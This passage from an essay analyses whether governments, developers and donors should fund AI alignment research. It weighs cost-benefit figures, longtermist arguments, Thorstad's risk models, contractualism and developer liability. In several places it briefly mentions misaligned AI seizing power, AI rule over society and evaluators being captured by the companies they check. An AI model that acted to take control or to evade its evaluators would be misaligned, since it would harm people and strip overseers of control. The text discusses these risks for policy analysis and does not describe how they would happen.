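Each of these calculations starts from a probability that nobody can measure. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and mention an earlier survey in which machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers when the questions were slightly reworded. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises similar doubts in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), a set of slides on Jones's paper. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society,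 who complained that many questions in the best-known survey take an "AI-doomer" perspective.

This matters less than it seems to for the size of the risk. The median answers in that survey were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but Jones used 1%, roughly Belrose and Pope's optimistic figure for an AI takeover. So the argument still holds on optimistic forecasts. It fails only if the risk is far below what even most optimists estimate, or if research does almost nothing to reduce it.

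The second possibility is more serious. To support their figure of a 0.1 percentage point cut in risk, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This may be a low bar, as they say, but people have no practice at telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million here, and the whole result depends on the difference. If a $10 billion research programme lowered the risk by one in a billion, its benefit would be worth only $3.4 million.

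Lashkari suggests that a society might also be averse to ambiguity, meaning that it dislikes unknown odds and prefers the option that turns out best under the worst plausible odds. Such a society spends more on alignment research if it is unsure how dangerous AI is, but less if it is unsure whether the research works, so ambiguity aversion doesn't clearly support either side.

Governments can't wait for better statistics on an event that would happen only once, but they can pay for research that makes guesses about it more accurate. Some alignment research does this directly by testing existing systems. Finding that those systems are safe would also be valuable, because it would free money for other uses.

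### Whether anyone values lives this way

The argument is partly that governments should be consistent. If a government will spend $10 million to prevent a death on the road, it should be willing to spend as much to prevent a death caused by AI. But governments are not very consistent. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the lives saved by cutting two major air pollutants, saying its past valuations were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the valuation method, told Carrier Management (2026) that this was unprecedented.

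The amount people would pay to avoid small, separate risks to themselves may also be a poor measure of the value of preventing everyone's death at once. The EPA warns in its guidelines that applying values from ordinary risks to catastrophic ones may introduce bias. According to EPA (2022), the agency's science advisers add that people may pay a different amount for protection that covers everybody than for protection that covers only their own household, but they found too little evidence to adjust for this.

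Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests Jones's figure against what the United States spends on protection from asteroids. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by roughly 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method suggests. Chevalier offers two explanations. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether the government is spending enough on such an unlikely event.

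The second explanation is more convincing. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority and only 9% opposed it. It is also hard to see why your own death would matter less to you if your children and friends died too. Low spending on asteroids is an example of the neglect that Shulman and Thornley criticise, so it can't by itself show that the neglect is reasonable. Even if $750,000 is the right figure, cutting the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $255 billion. That is less than the cost of Shulman and Thornley's whole package, but many times the cost of the AI part.

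Chevalier's other objection is harder to answer. A country that pays for alignment research protects everyone, so other countries can benefit without contributing. Each country will therefore spend too little, although the research is still worth funding for any country whose own benefit exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. On their cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but reasonable for a group of countries.

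All of these calculations leave out disasters that people survive. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of political power, and an AI takeover might leave everyone alive but with no say over their future. The value of a statistical life is a price for avoiding death, and governments have no comparable price for avoiding this loss of control. Most people would pay something to avoid permanent subjection, so the true figure is higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

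### Other claims on the same money

A project that passes a cost-benefit test is worth more than it costs, but another project may be a better use of the money. The result also depends on the test. American medical researchers often judge a treatment by its cost per year of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, Shulman and Thornley's package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000, an older threshold still in common use, the package as a whole fails, though they believe many of its parts would pass.

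The risk of other disasters also reduces the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe, because somebody who escapes it might still die in a nuclear war. Jones accounts for this by discounting the future more heavily. The effect is small as long as the other risks are small. For example, an 8% chance of dying in some other catastrophe reduces the value by about 8%.

Competition for the budget is a bigger problem. Lashkari points out that the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the harms more concrete. It would be strange to spend 8% on AI before doing more about climate change. The objection has much less force against the $10 billion over a decade that Shulman and Thornley have in mind for AI safety and governance. That is about 0.003% of American GDP a year, and a government could spend that much without giving up its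 climate policy or pandemic defences.

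## The case from future generations

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts people alive now and few others. Longtermists object that this leaves out most of what an existential catastrophe would destroy, because the people who could live after this century may vastly outnumber everyone alive during it. If they are right, premise 3 becomes much stronger, and a small cut in the risk from AI could be worth more than anything else a government or donor might buy. But this argument depends on assumptions that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, such as the EPA's, does not need.

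### Arriving late and never arriving

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many potential lives are lost while the energy of stars goes unused. His argument depends only on the estimates being huge. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

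Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though the argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. If a settled future would last a billion years at a steady level, arriving 10 million years late would lose 1% of it. Raising the chance of arriving at all by one percentage point would gain 1% of it in expectation. A one-point cut in existential risk is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years, and a cut of one in a billion makes up for a one-year delay. For a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, Bostrom concludes, reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four".

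The comparison mainly supports premise 6, because it weighs safety against speed. It doesn't show that anyone knows how to make AI safer. It also assumes that waiting is harmless. If engineered pandemics carry a 3% existential risk per century, as Toby Ord estimates, each year spent waiting for a technology that could stop them adds about 0.03 percentage points of risk. To lower the overall risk, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that.

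Bostrom made a more cautious calculation in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by counting only future people on Earth. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ people have yet to live. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. The paper also proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes. Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

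### What a billion dollars might buy

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future. They compare work on future risks with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the effects of present actions need not fade, because some conditions last a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is one such condition, and rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, since software doesn't age, can copy itself and could watch every part of society. They describe two ways this rule might come about. A misaligned system might take over, or an authoritarian government might build superintelligence first, crush its opponents and hand power to an AI that shares its ideology. Alignment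 research addresses only the first, since the second requires an AI that is aligned with the dictator.

Their calculation for AI starts with a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence over the coming century. They consider this highly conservative, since expert estimates tend to lie between 1% and 10%. They then assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on safety and policy would remove at least 1% of that risk. This would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or by one in a trillion for each $100 spent. Finally, they multiply this reduction by the number of people, or beings of similar moral status, they expect to live in the future.

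| Estimate | Expected future beings | Value of $100 spent on AI, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
| Restricted: Earth only, no digital minds | 10¹⁴ | 100 |

Even on the estimate in the last row, AI safety spending does 4,000 times better than bednets. But Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety work achieves. If the risk were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate, and bednets would be 25 times better. They think it unreasonable to be that pessimistic about both at once. That is fair, but pessimism about the research alone would bring the estimate most of the way down to that figure.

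When they wrote, the one major foundation focused on the problem was also spending under $30 million a year on it. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already devoted 10% of its GDP to such causes. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, similarly find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about a more expansive one. The calculation can therefore support spending another billion dollars even if it does not support continuing to a hundred billion.

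The size of the future also cannot make up for a weak case on premises 1 and 2, because it only multiplies whatever risk those premises establish. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that doubts about AI catastrophe weaken the case for longtermism too, because longtermists often name AI as the leading existential risk of this century.

The argument also fails under ordinary discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill give future lives full weight, as nearly all moral philosophers do, but many economists disagree.

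### Why a high risk can lower the stakes

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) accepts that future lives count fully and that we should maximise expected value. It still finds that reducing existential risk may be worth far less than longtermists believe, because humanity cannot expect to survive long in a dangerous world.

Suppose each century of human life has value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*, through this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

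*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a research programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the rest, which comes to *v*/*r*. The programme therefore gains

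*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk both gain half a century's worth of value. When the risk is higher, the programme removes more danger, but there is less of a future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of one century.

Assuming that the future improves over time strengthens the case less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by 10% this century alone is worth 4.5*v*, compared with 0.1*v* without growth. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century, without growth, is worth about 0.56*v*.

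*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a related result in economics, finding that extinction risk makes a society more impatient, so the greater the danger, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. The paper treats this as a cause of underinvestment and calls for institutions that would make collective decisions more farsighted. On Thorstad's model, however, spending less may be the correct response to a high risk of extinction.

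The model shows how low the risk must be for the enormous estimates to hold. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10,000 more expected centuries requires a constant risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last a billion years, and the average risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century to give even a 1 in 100 million chance of that. *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a summary of another paper by Thorstad, reports the same general objection that the leading models inflate the value of reducing the risk by leaving out morally relevant parameters.

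Still, *v* is very large. If a century contains 10 billion lives, the total risk is 20% and AI accounts for half of it, then spending $1 billion to remove 1% of the AI risk gains 50 million lives at $20 each, which is 200 times better than bednets. With Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious 0.1% for AI and the total still at 20%, the same money gains 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, which is twice as good as bednets. If Thorstad is right, alignment research can still be an excellent use of money, but its supporters have to show what the research achieves, because they can no longer rely on the size of the future to outweigh every alternative.

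### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

A very large value returns if the risk is high now but soon falls and stays low, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, counting this one, and let the risk then drop to *s* per century. The programme now gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The part before the plus sign is never more than *v*. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. For a programme that removes a tenth of a 20% risk, the gains in centuries of value are:

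| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it only for a weekend and should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever happens, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

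AI might be a one-time risk, because a civilisation builds its first superhuman systems only once, but surviving that transition would not secure a long future if other existential risks continued. Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six, including 10% from AI. Without the AI risk, about 7% per century would remain, which gives an expected future of roughly 13 centuries. For a much longer future, aligned AI would also have to protect people from the other dangers.

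Thorstad examines whether greater wisdom, greater wealth or settling other planets would end the danger, and finds none of these convincing. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, for example, but Ord estimates that natural risks are tiny, and Martian colonists would be unlikely to stop a machine that had already taken control of Earth. Thorstad defers the question of whether AI itself would end the danger, which is a large omission for anyone deciding whether to fund alignment research.

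In a 2022 comment quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argues that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, among other things, and could also act as a police force, enforcing a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists what such a future would require. Aligned AI must stay aligned indefinitely, keep misaligned AI from appearing later, and be able to deal with every other existential risk. People with bad aims must never control an AI that faithfully does what its operator wants, and no unforeseen danger can strike first. Some of these conditions conflict with things people value. For example, a system that reliably stops anyone from making a deadly virus might have to watch everyone, and voters may reject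 it.

A further reason for doubt comes from *ASI existential risk*. Nielsen (2025) thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence confers, along with easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. On that view, perfectly obedient AI could make the world more dangerous, and Shulman's AI police would have to be in place before it gave too many people the means of mass destruction.

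If each of Rethink Priorities' five conditions independently had a 75% chance of holding, there would be a 24% chance that all five hold. At 50% each, the chance would be 3%. These figures may be too low because the conditions are not independent. An AI that could stop pandemics could probably also stop a rogue AI. Rethink Priorities counts 18 premises in the full case, including moral ones, and thinks it reasonable to put a low probability on all of them being true, perhaps below 1%.

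Aligned AI could bring lasting safety, but nobody has shown that this is likely. For someone who maximises expected value, a possibility may be enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to one in a million per century. If it does, removing a tenth of today's 20% risk would be worth about 16,000 centuries, so that 1% chance alone adds about 160 centuries to the expected value.

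### People who might never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so none of them is worse off. Many people share a related intuition that a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but does have a reason not to have a child whose life would be nothing but pain. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. The philosopher Jan Narveson favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating more happy people. Someone who agrees with him can accept Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10²⁴ future lives and still see no loss if those lives never begin.

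The asymmetry has the awkward implication that an empty future is better than any large one. Any large future will contain some miserable lives, which count against it, while its happy lives count for nothing. Extinction would therefore be good, apart from the harm to the people it killed. Defenders can avoid this conclusion by letting happy lives offset miserable ones, but they then have to explain why a happy life can offset a harm yet has no value when there is no harm to offset.

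Strict person-affecting views also struggle with climate change. A climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so a different policy leads to different people being alive in 2150. Those people cannot complain that a lax policy made them worse off, because under a stricter one they would never have been born. Greaves and MacAskill think it obvious that governments should act on climate change, although nearly all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born. A "wide" person-affecting view can agree, because it matches the members of one possible population with those of another and compares how well they fare, even if they are different people.

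Greaves and MacAskill argue that, for someone who sees no value in creating happy people, the risk from AI differs from the risk from an asteroid. An AI that seized power might fill the galaxy with AI workers, and if those workers were conscious, a vast population would exist with or without the takeover. Alignment research would then affect how well that population lived, which matters even on this view. The research would matter still more if the workers suffered.

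This reply works only if the machines can feel something, and nobody knows whether they will. If an AI takeover leads to a galaxy of unconscious machines, nobody is there to fare well or badly, so on a person-affecting view the takeover is like extinction.

Even if the objection fully succeeds, the case from people alive today remains. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that extinction would shorten 6 billion lives by about 40 years each. He considered this a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important, though not more important than everything else. But he also thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some people already alive would survive long enough to enjoy what advanced technology could offer, perhaps including billions of years of subjective life.

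That possibility raises the stakes of a catastrophe for people alive today, but it also gives them a reason to hurry, because they gain nothing from a good future that arrives after they have died of old age. Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who counts all possible lives equally should always choose safety over speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the two. He returned to that problem in 2026. So a person-affecting view leaves a strong case for alignment research but a much weaker one for delaying AI.

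### Small chances of vast futures

Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one and the 1,000 will die. Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if it demands such gambles no matter how small the chance, as long as the prize is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

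They answer with an argument from Beckstead and Thomas (2020). You start with the 1,000 certain lives and are offered a swap that lowers your chance of success by a thousandth of its current level but makes the prize vastly larger. The swap seems worth taking, and so does each later swap on the same terms. After about 27,600 swaps, your chance is one in a trillion. To avoid ending up there, you must either refuse a swap at some point or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Refusing means holding that no prize, however large, could make up for losing a thousandth of your chance. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and show that it leads to extreme caution in other choices.

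The argument shows that every option has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that fanaticism has the fewest. Greaves and MacAskill agree that the question is open, but they also give a more practical reply. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. People aren't considered fanatical for wearing a helmet to reduce the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride.

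An individual donor faces much longer odds. If credit is shared in proportion to the money given, a $10,000 gift accounts for one chance in 10 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the worry may have force at that level. But if 100,000 people each kept their $10,000 because it was so unlikely to matter, they would fail to fund a programme that they all thought worth its price. Donors can reasonably judge such a gift as part of the programme it helps to pay for.

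The helmet comparison does not address a second small probability, the chance that humanity will fill the Milky Way with 10³⁶ people. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that yields 10²⁴ expected lives. A government might act on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and still refuse to base its budget on a one-in-a-trillion chance of a galactic civilisation.

If that government counts only people on Earth, the case for alignment research again depends on how long humanity is likely to last. Even at a constant risk of 20% per century, the research would beat bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, unless $1 billion prevents less than half the share of AI catastrophes they suppose.

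## The case from duty, consent and responsibility

The arguments based on people alive today and on future generations both add up expected deaths. They leave out who causes a danger and whether the people in danger agreed to it, but most people think both matter. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver approaching a bridge that has started to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A passenger can refuse without working out how many descendants the people in the car might have. If the driver jumps without asking, he wrongs the passengers even if they all land safely. He is also more responsible than anyone else for keeping them safe.

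### Creating a danger

Someone who digs a pit beside a footpath must fence it, while a neighbour who notices the pit should perhaps warn people but need not buy the fence. The digger has this duty even if the money could do more good elsewhere. A digger who left the pit open and gave the price of a fence to a malaria charity might save more lives, but would still have wronged anyone who fell in. The objection that other causes do more good per dollar therefore has little force for AI developers. If their systems are dangerous, their budgets should give priority to making them safe over making them more capable. This supports premise 6 without any estimate of the size of the future.

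The law treats some dangerous trades similarly. Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock must pay for the damage even if it took every known precaution. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, would apply this rule to developers of the most powerful AI systems. But under current American law, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, victims generally have to prove that the developer omitted a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. That gives developers no reason to look for new precautions, which is much of what alignment research does.

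Liability has limits too. It works only if the company can afford to pay, and it cannot compensate anyone for extinction because nobody would survive to sue. An essay in Lawfare suggests making the leading AI companies share the cost of any disaster one of them causes, which would give each of them a reason to fund safety research that its rivals can use.

Although people who use AI also create dangers, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a general-purpose model can be a threat because of what it is able to do, however people use it. If so, much of the responsibility lies with the people who gave it those abilities, including employees. The AI Daily Brief reports that over 1,100 staff of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington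 to stop work it could stop itself. This criticism applies more to the executives who signed than to junior researchers, who could not stop the work by leaving. But junior researchers can still ask to work on safety, report problems or resign, as some have.

A state that allows AI development and taxes the profits also takes on some responsibility. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the right to life in international law and on the precautionary principle, which holds roughly that governments should not wait for proof before acting against a serious threat. This is mainly a duty to make rules. But regulators can't enforce a safety rule without a way to tell whether a model is safe, so the duty also implies some public spending on research.

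Developers should pay for most alignment research because they create the risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a tax credit for developers' alignment and safety research, which would shift part of the cost to taxpayers, who didn't create the risk. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, a forum post, fits the argument better because it suggests taxing AI companies and giving the money to non-profit researchers. Developers don't have to do the research themselves to meet their duty. But outsiders can't study a model they have no access to, so a developer's duty probably includes giving them access as well as paying them.

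If a stranger pushes a child into a pond and walks off, everyone else there still has a duty to pull the child out. Donors are in roughly the same position as those bystanders if developers neglect alignment research. But donors have only an ordinary duty to help, which they must weigh against every other call for their help.

### Risking people's lives without asking

When Google tested self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, some residents slashed their tyres and threw rocks at them. One complained that nobody had asked her family whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use the case to ask what is wrong with exposing people to a risk that never turns into harm. They consider several answers, including that people have an interest in controlling the dangers they face, and that a risk takes away safe options, as traps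 laid along a path would. They think these answers overlook the power of the person who imposes the risk. A slave with a kind master may be able to do whatever he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind. People whose safety depends on the goodwill of a company they can't control are unfree in a similar way.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to have other people expose you to danger, but points out that if everyone could enforce it, anyone could stop anyone else from driving. His final rule is that people may override this right only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. He rejects the condition that total benefits merely exceed total risks, because it would let a factory poison its neighbours for the profit of people elsewhere. He also doesn't require each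 risk to benefit the person who bears it. A stranger's driving does nothing for you, but you benefit from a system in which you may drive too.

It would be hard for AI development to meet this condition, because a farmer with no electricity faces the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder but may benefit much less.

Häggström agrees that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understand it. He also wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would personally accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might protect people from other dangers. Häggström points out that such a limit cannot apply to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk,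 humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

### What each person could reject

Contractualism offers a way to work out how much safety people can demand. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible only if no one could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Scanlon doesn't add together different people's complaints. In his example, Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Millions of annoyed viewers don't outweigh Jones, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

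Risk makes this harder to apply. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) describes a government that must either cause a man in Florida to lose his leg or release dust that will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. The ex ante view judges complaints by people's prospects beforehand. Each Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, so if complaints shrink with probability, the man in Florida has the strongest one, even though it seems obvious that the government should sacrifice the leg. The ex post view judges complaints by how people end up, so the Californian who dies has the strongest one. Steuwer defends a form of the ex ante view on which the victim's real risk is 100%, because that person already has a gene that makes the dust fatal. If a random device picked the victim instead, Steuwer would allow the government to release the dust.

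Extinction largely avoids the puzzle. A single disaster would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. If that chance is 1%, each person on Earth has a complaint 400,000 times as strong as a Californian's, even without adding different people's complaints together.

Suppose developers could cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% by spending $10 billion on research, which would cost each of 10 million shareholders $1,000. Each shareholder could object to the loss, but without the research everyone else would face an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The average American would pay about $10,000 to avoid that, judging by the value of a statistical life. The shareholders therefore have the weaker complaint until another $10 billion would cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. This comparison makes it fairly clear how far developers can reasonably be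 asked to reduce a risk, but it requires knowing how much the research would reduce it.

Contractualism requires much less of donors. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that a contractualist should favour the Against Malaria Foundation. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 100,000, while the same sum saves about 250,000 lives if spent on bednets. If 500 million people shared the nets, each one's risk of death would fall by 1 in 2,000 on average. Each of them would have a claim on the donor 50 times as strong as anyone's claim to protection from AI, and a contractualist wouldn't care that eight billion people have the weaker claim.

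Counting future people changes little. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* that work against catastrophic risk typically gives future people "extremely weak claims of assistance", whether judged ex ante or ex post. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, he concludes that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. Someone who finds the expected-value arguments unconvincing for this reason can still demand a great deal of the companies that create the risk.

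### The benefits, and the option of not building

Sick people can complain about delays to AI progress. Suppose a patient will die without a new treatment, and faster progress offers a 10% chance of finding one in time. That patient loses more from a delay than a healthy person loses from a 1% risk of extinction, so if only the strongest complaint counts, developers should hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he went into biology hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and he gives AI's benefits as one reason not to stop developing it.

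But a duty to help people is usually weaker than a duty not to endanger them. A drug company that thinks it has found a cure can't put it in the water supply to reach patients sooner. The patient's complaint is also much stronger against a permanent ban than against safety research that causes little delay. And on Hansson's rule, developers owe people a fair share of the benefits for exposing them to the risk, and they still have a duty to reduce that risk.

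Amodei says the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. This is a good argument for alignment research, because developers can't make those choices well without better methods. It also makes developers more responsible for the danger that remains, since their choices affect how dangerous a system is.

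It is a weaker answer to the taxi passengers, who would want a say even if the danger of the jump depended on the driver's skill. A company also controls only its own systems. Another Lawfare essay quotes Anthropic's defence that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. Amodei adds that Anthropic's example pushes rivals to behave better, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Häggström, writing about AI companies generally, replies that believing someone else will do it anyway may explain their behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

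He concludes that racing ahead is wrong and that the companies should stop, with strict regulation to enforce this. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) similarly objects that the alignment debate assumes people should build artificial general intelligence. Not building a dangerous system satisfies the duties to prevent harm and to get consent. If the remaining risk is too high, spending more on research doesn't entitle a developer to go ahead.

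However, halting AI development and funding alignment research conflict less than they seem to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Scientists are unlikely to reach that agreement without alignment research. Only a permanent ban would make such research unnecessary for future systems, and existing systems would still need it.

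### Who sets the limits

If Anthropic came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, Amodei writes, "we would stop". That leaves the decision to Anthropic. Maheshwari and Nyholm have the same concern about the kind master, who decides for himself how to use his power. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes the people who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it, and uses the idea of domination to analyse cases where people have no say in decisions that harm them. The heads of AI companies belong to all three groups, while many people are only exposed.

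Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a political version of this complaint about Amodei's September plan for slowing AI development. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that AI needs regulation, but denies that companies should set the terms of their own restraint. The plan would put outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies, much as supervisors work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts. In a newsletter about the article, he says companies would soon slow themselves down if they were liable for their products hacking websites. Noah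 (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't design.

The evidence so far partly supports Karpf. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by METR's researchers, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could work only on questions that OpenAI had agreed to. But METR's researchers criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators. A law could provide the force that Karpf says is missing, though a company would still be helping to write its own rules.

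The same problem arises with alignment research, because a company that chooses the projects can avoid questions it would rather leave unanswered. Developers can fund the research without that power by giving the money to a body that picks projects independently. OpenAI's contribution to the British government's alignment fund is a step in this direction.

Nobody has sought the world's consent to AI development, but surveys have measured what Americans think of its pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right. Majorities of both parties' supporters chose "too quickly", and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Because survey answers can depend heavily on wording,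 *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% chose a middle answer.

These polls make it hard to claim that Americans have consented to the present pace of AI development, though they don't show that Americans oppose building AI. People who think it is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found plenty of hope as well as worry. The polls support slowing down more directly than they support alignment research, which could leave the pace unchanged, but the public's wish for human control is a reason for both.

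People elsewhere are more positive about AI. Gallup found that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But liking AI is different from accepting a risk of extinction, and people outside the United States can't vote for the government that regulates OpenAI and Anthropic.

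## What extra funding would buy and why companies underspend

Developers may have a duty to do more alignment research, but premise 5 is about what they will pay for in practice. The leading AI companies already employ alignment researchers, who have produced some of the best evidence on how models go wrong. So anyone who thinks the companies will do too little has to explain why.

### Who gains from the research

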